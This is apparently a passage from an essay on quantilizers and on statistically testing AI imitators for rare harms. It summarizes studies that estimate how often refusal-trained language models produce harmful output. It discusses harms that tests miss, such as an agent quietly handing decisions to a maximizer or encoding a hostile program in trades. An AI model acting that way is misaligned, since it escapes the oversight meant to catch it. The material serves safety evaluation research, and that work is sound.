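Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing with a few samples can miss harmful answers that a model rarely gives. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Best-of-10,000 also draws 10,000 candidates per request, so with a utility function that ranked harmful answers first, it would select a harmful answer for most of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

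Their remedy is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, and sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. On average, this gives the original model's rate of harm. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

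However, an estimate from 500 samples is not an upper bound. Suppose the original model does some unusual kind of harm with probability 10⁻⁴, but the unsafe version does it with probability only 10⁻⁶. Then 500 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be too low with nothing in the samples to show the problem. I expect this method to be most useful for finding bad imitators before using 30,000 samples to get a proper bound.

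Results for one prompt also don't carry over well to others. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A designer who wants to bound the average cost has to sample situations as well as answers, in the proportions the agent will meet.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt and keep the answer to each prompt fixed. Their method draws a set of prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts from them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

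The harms in these tests were excessively long answers and, for the open models, endless repetition, both of which a program can measure. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how often these harms occur in real use. A quantilizer's designer would have to replace that distribution with real situations.

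### Harms that nobody recognises

A designer who can recognise a harm on sight can forbid it without using a quantilizer. The human base is meant to guard against harms nobody has thought of, and a test with a narrow F does not cover those.

MIRI gives an example of an action that a judge might miss. An agent could hand its decisions over to a maximizer, because the maximizer would score better. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. But delegating may only involve starting a program, and a judge who looks for damage will find none. If the imitator delegates once in 1,000 decisions and people never do, it can pass every test for visible harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer could delegate in one decision out of ten.

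The best reply is that F can be very broad, and nobody has to know which of its functions describe harms, because the test only compares how often people and the imitator do each thing. A function that flags "starts a program that makes its own decisions" would expose this imitator even if everyone involved thought starting such programs was harmless.

For example, F could contain every yes/no question of up to 180 characters about an action, as answered by one fixed language model that had no access to the test data. At eight bits per character, there are about 2¹⁴⁴⁰ such questions. With s = 10⁻³, the allowance for q = 0.1, the formula (ln N + 3)/s gives about a million demonstrations, which is about as many as AgiBot World Beta has. If NVIDIA's million hours contain 340 million demonstrations, the upper estimate, they would be enough for questions of up to 61,000 characters.

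I find this reply convincing about data but not about computation. The million demonstrations would contain enough information to reveal the imitator's error, but someone would still have to find the right question among 2¹⁴⁴⁰. Another model could propose likely ones, and a long search that found no error would justify more trust in the imitator. It wouldn't certify the imitator, because a question that reveals an error could still exist.

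Some harms may also be outside any F that a computer can evaluate. To flag only the trades that spell out a hostile program in Taylor's example, a function would have to decode them and work out what the program does. If the code is encrypted, there may be no practical function that can do this, although total variation distance would still count the difference.

A limited F can cover every harm if the designer knows enough about people. Total variation distance equals the difference between the imitator's and people's probabilities on a single set, the actions that the imitator makes too likely. Under realizability, F needs only one such set for each model in the class Π. Bun and colleagues use this idea to test total variation for structured distributions, such as those described by small decision trees. Testing then takes on the order of log|Π|/s² demonstrations, about as many as training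 does when its guarantee relies on total variation.
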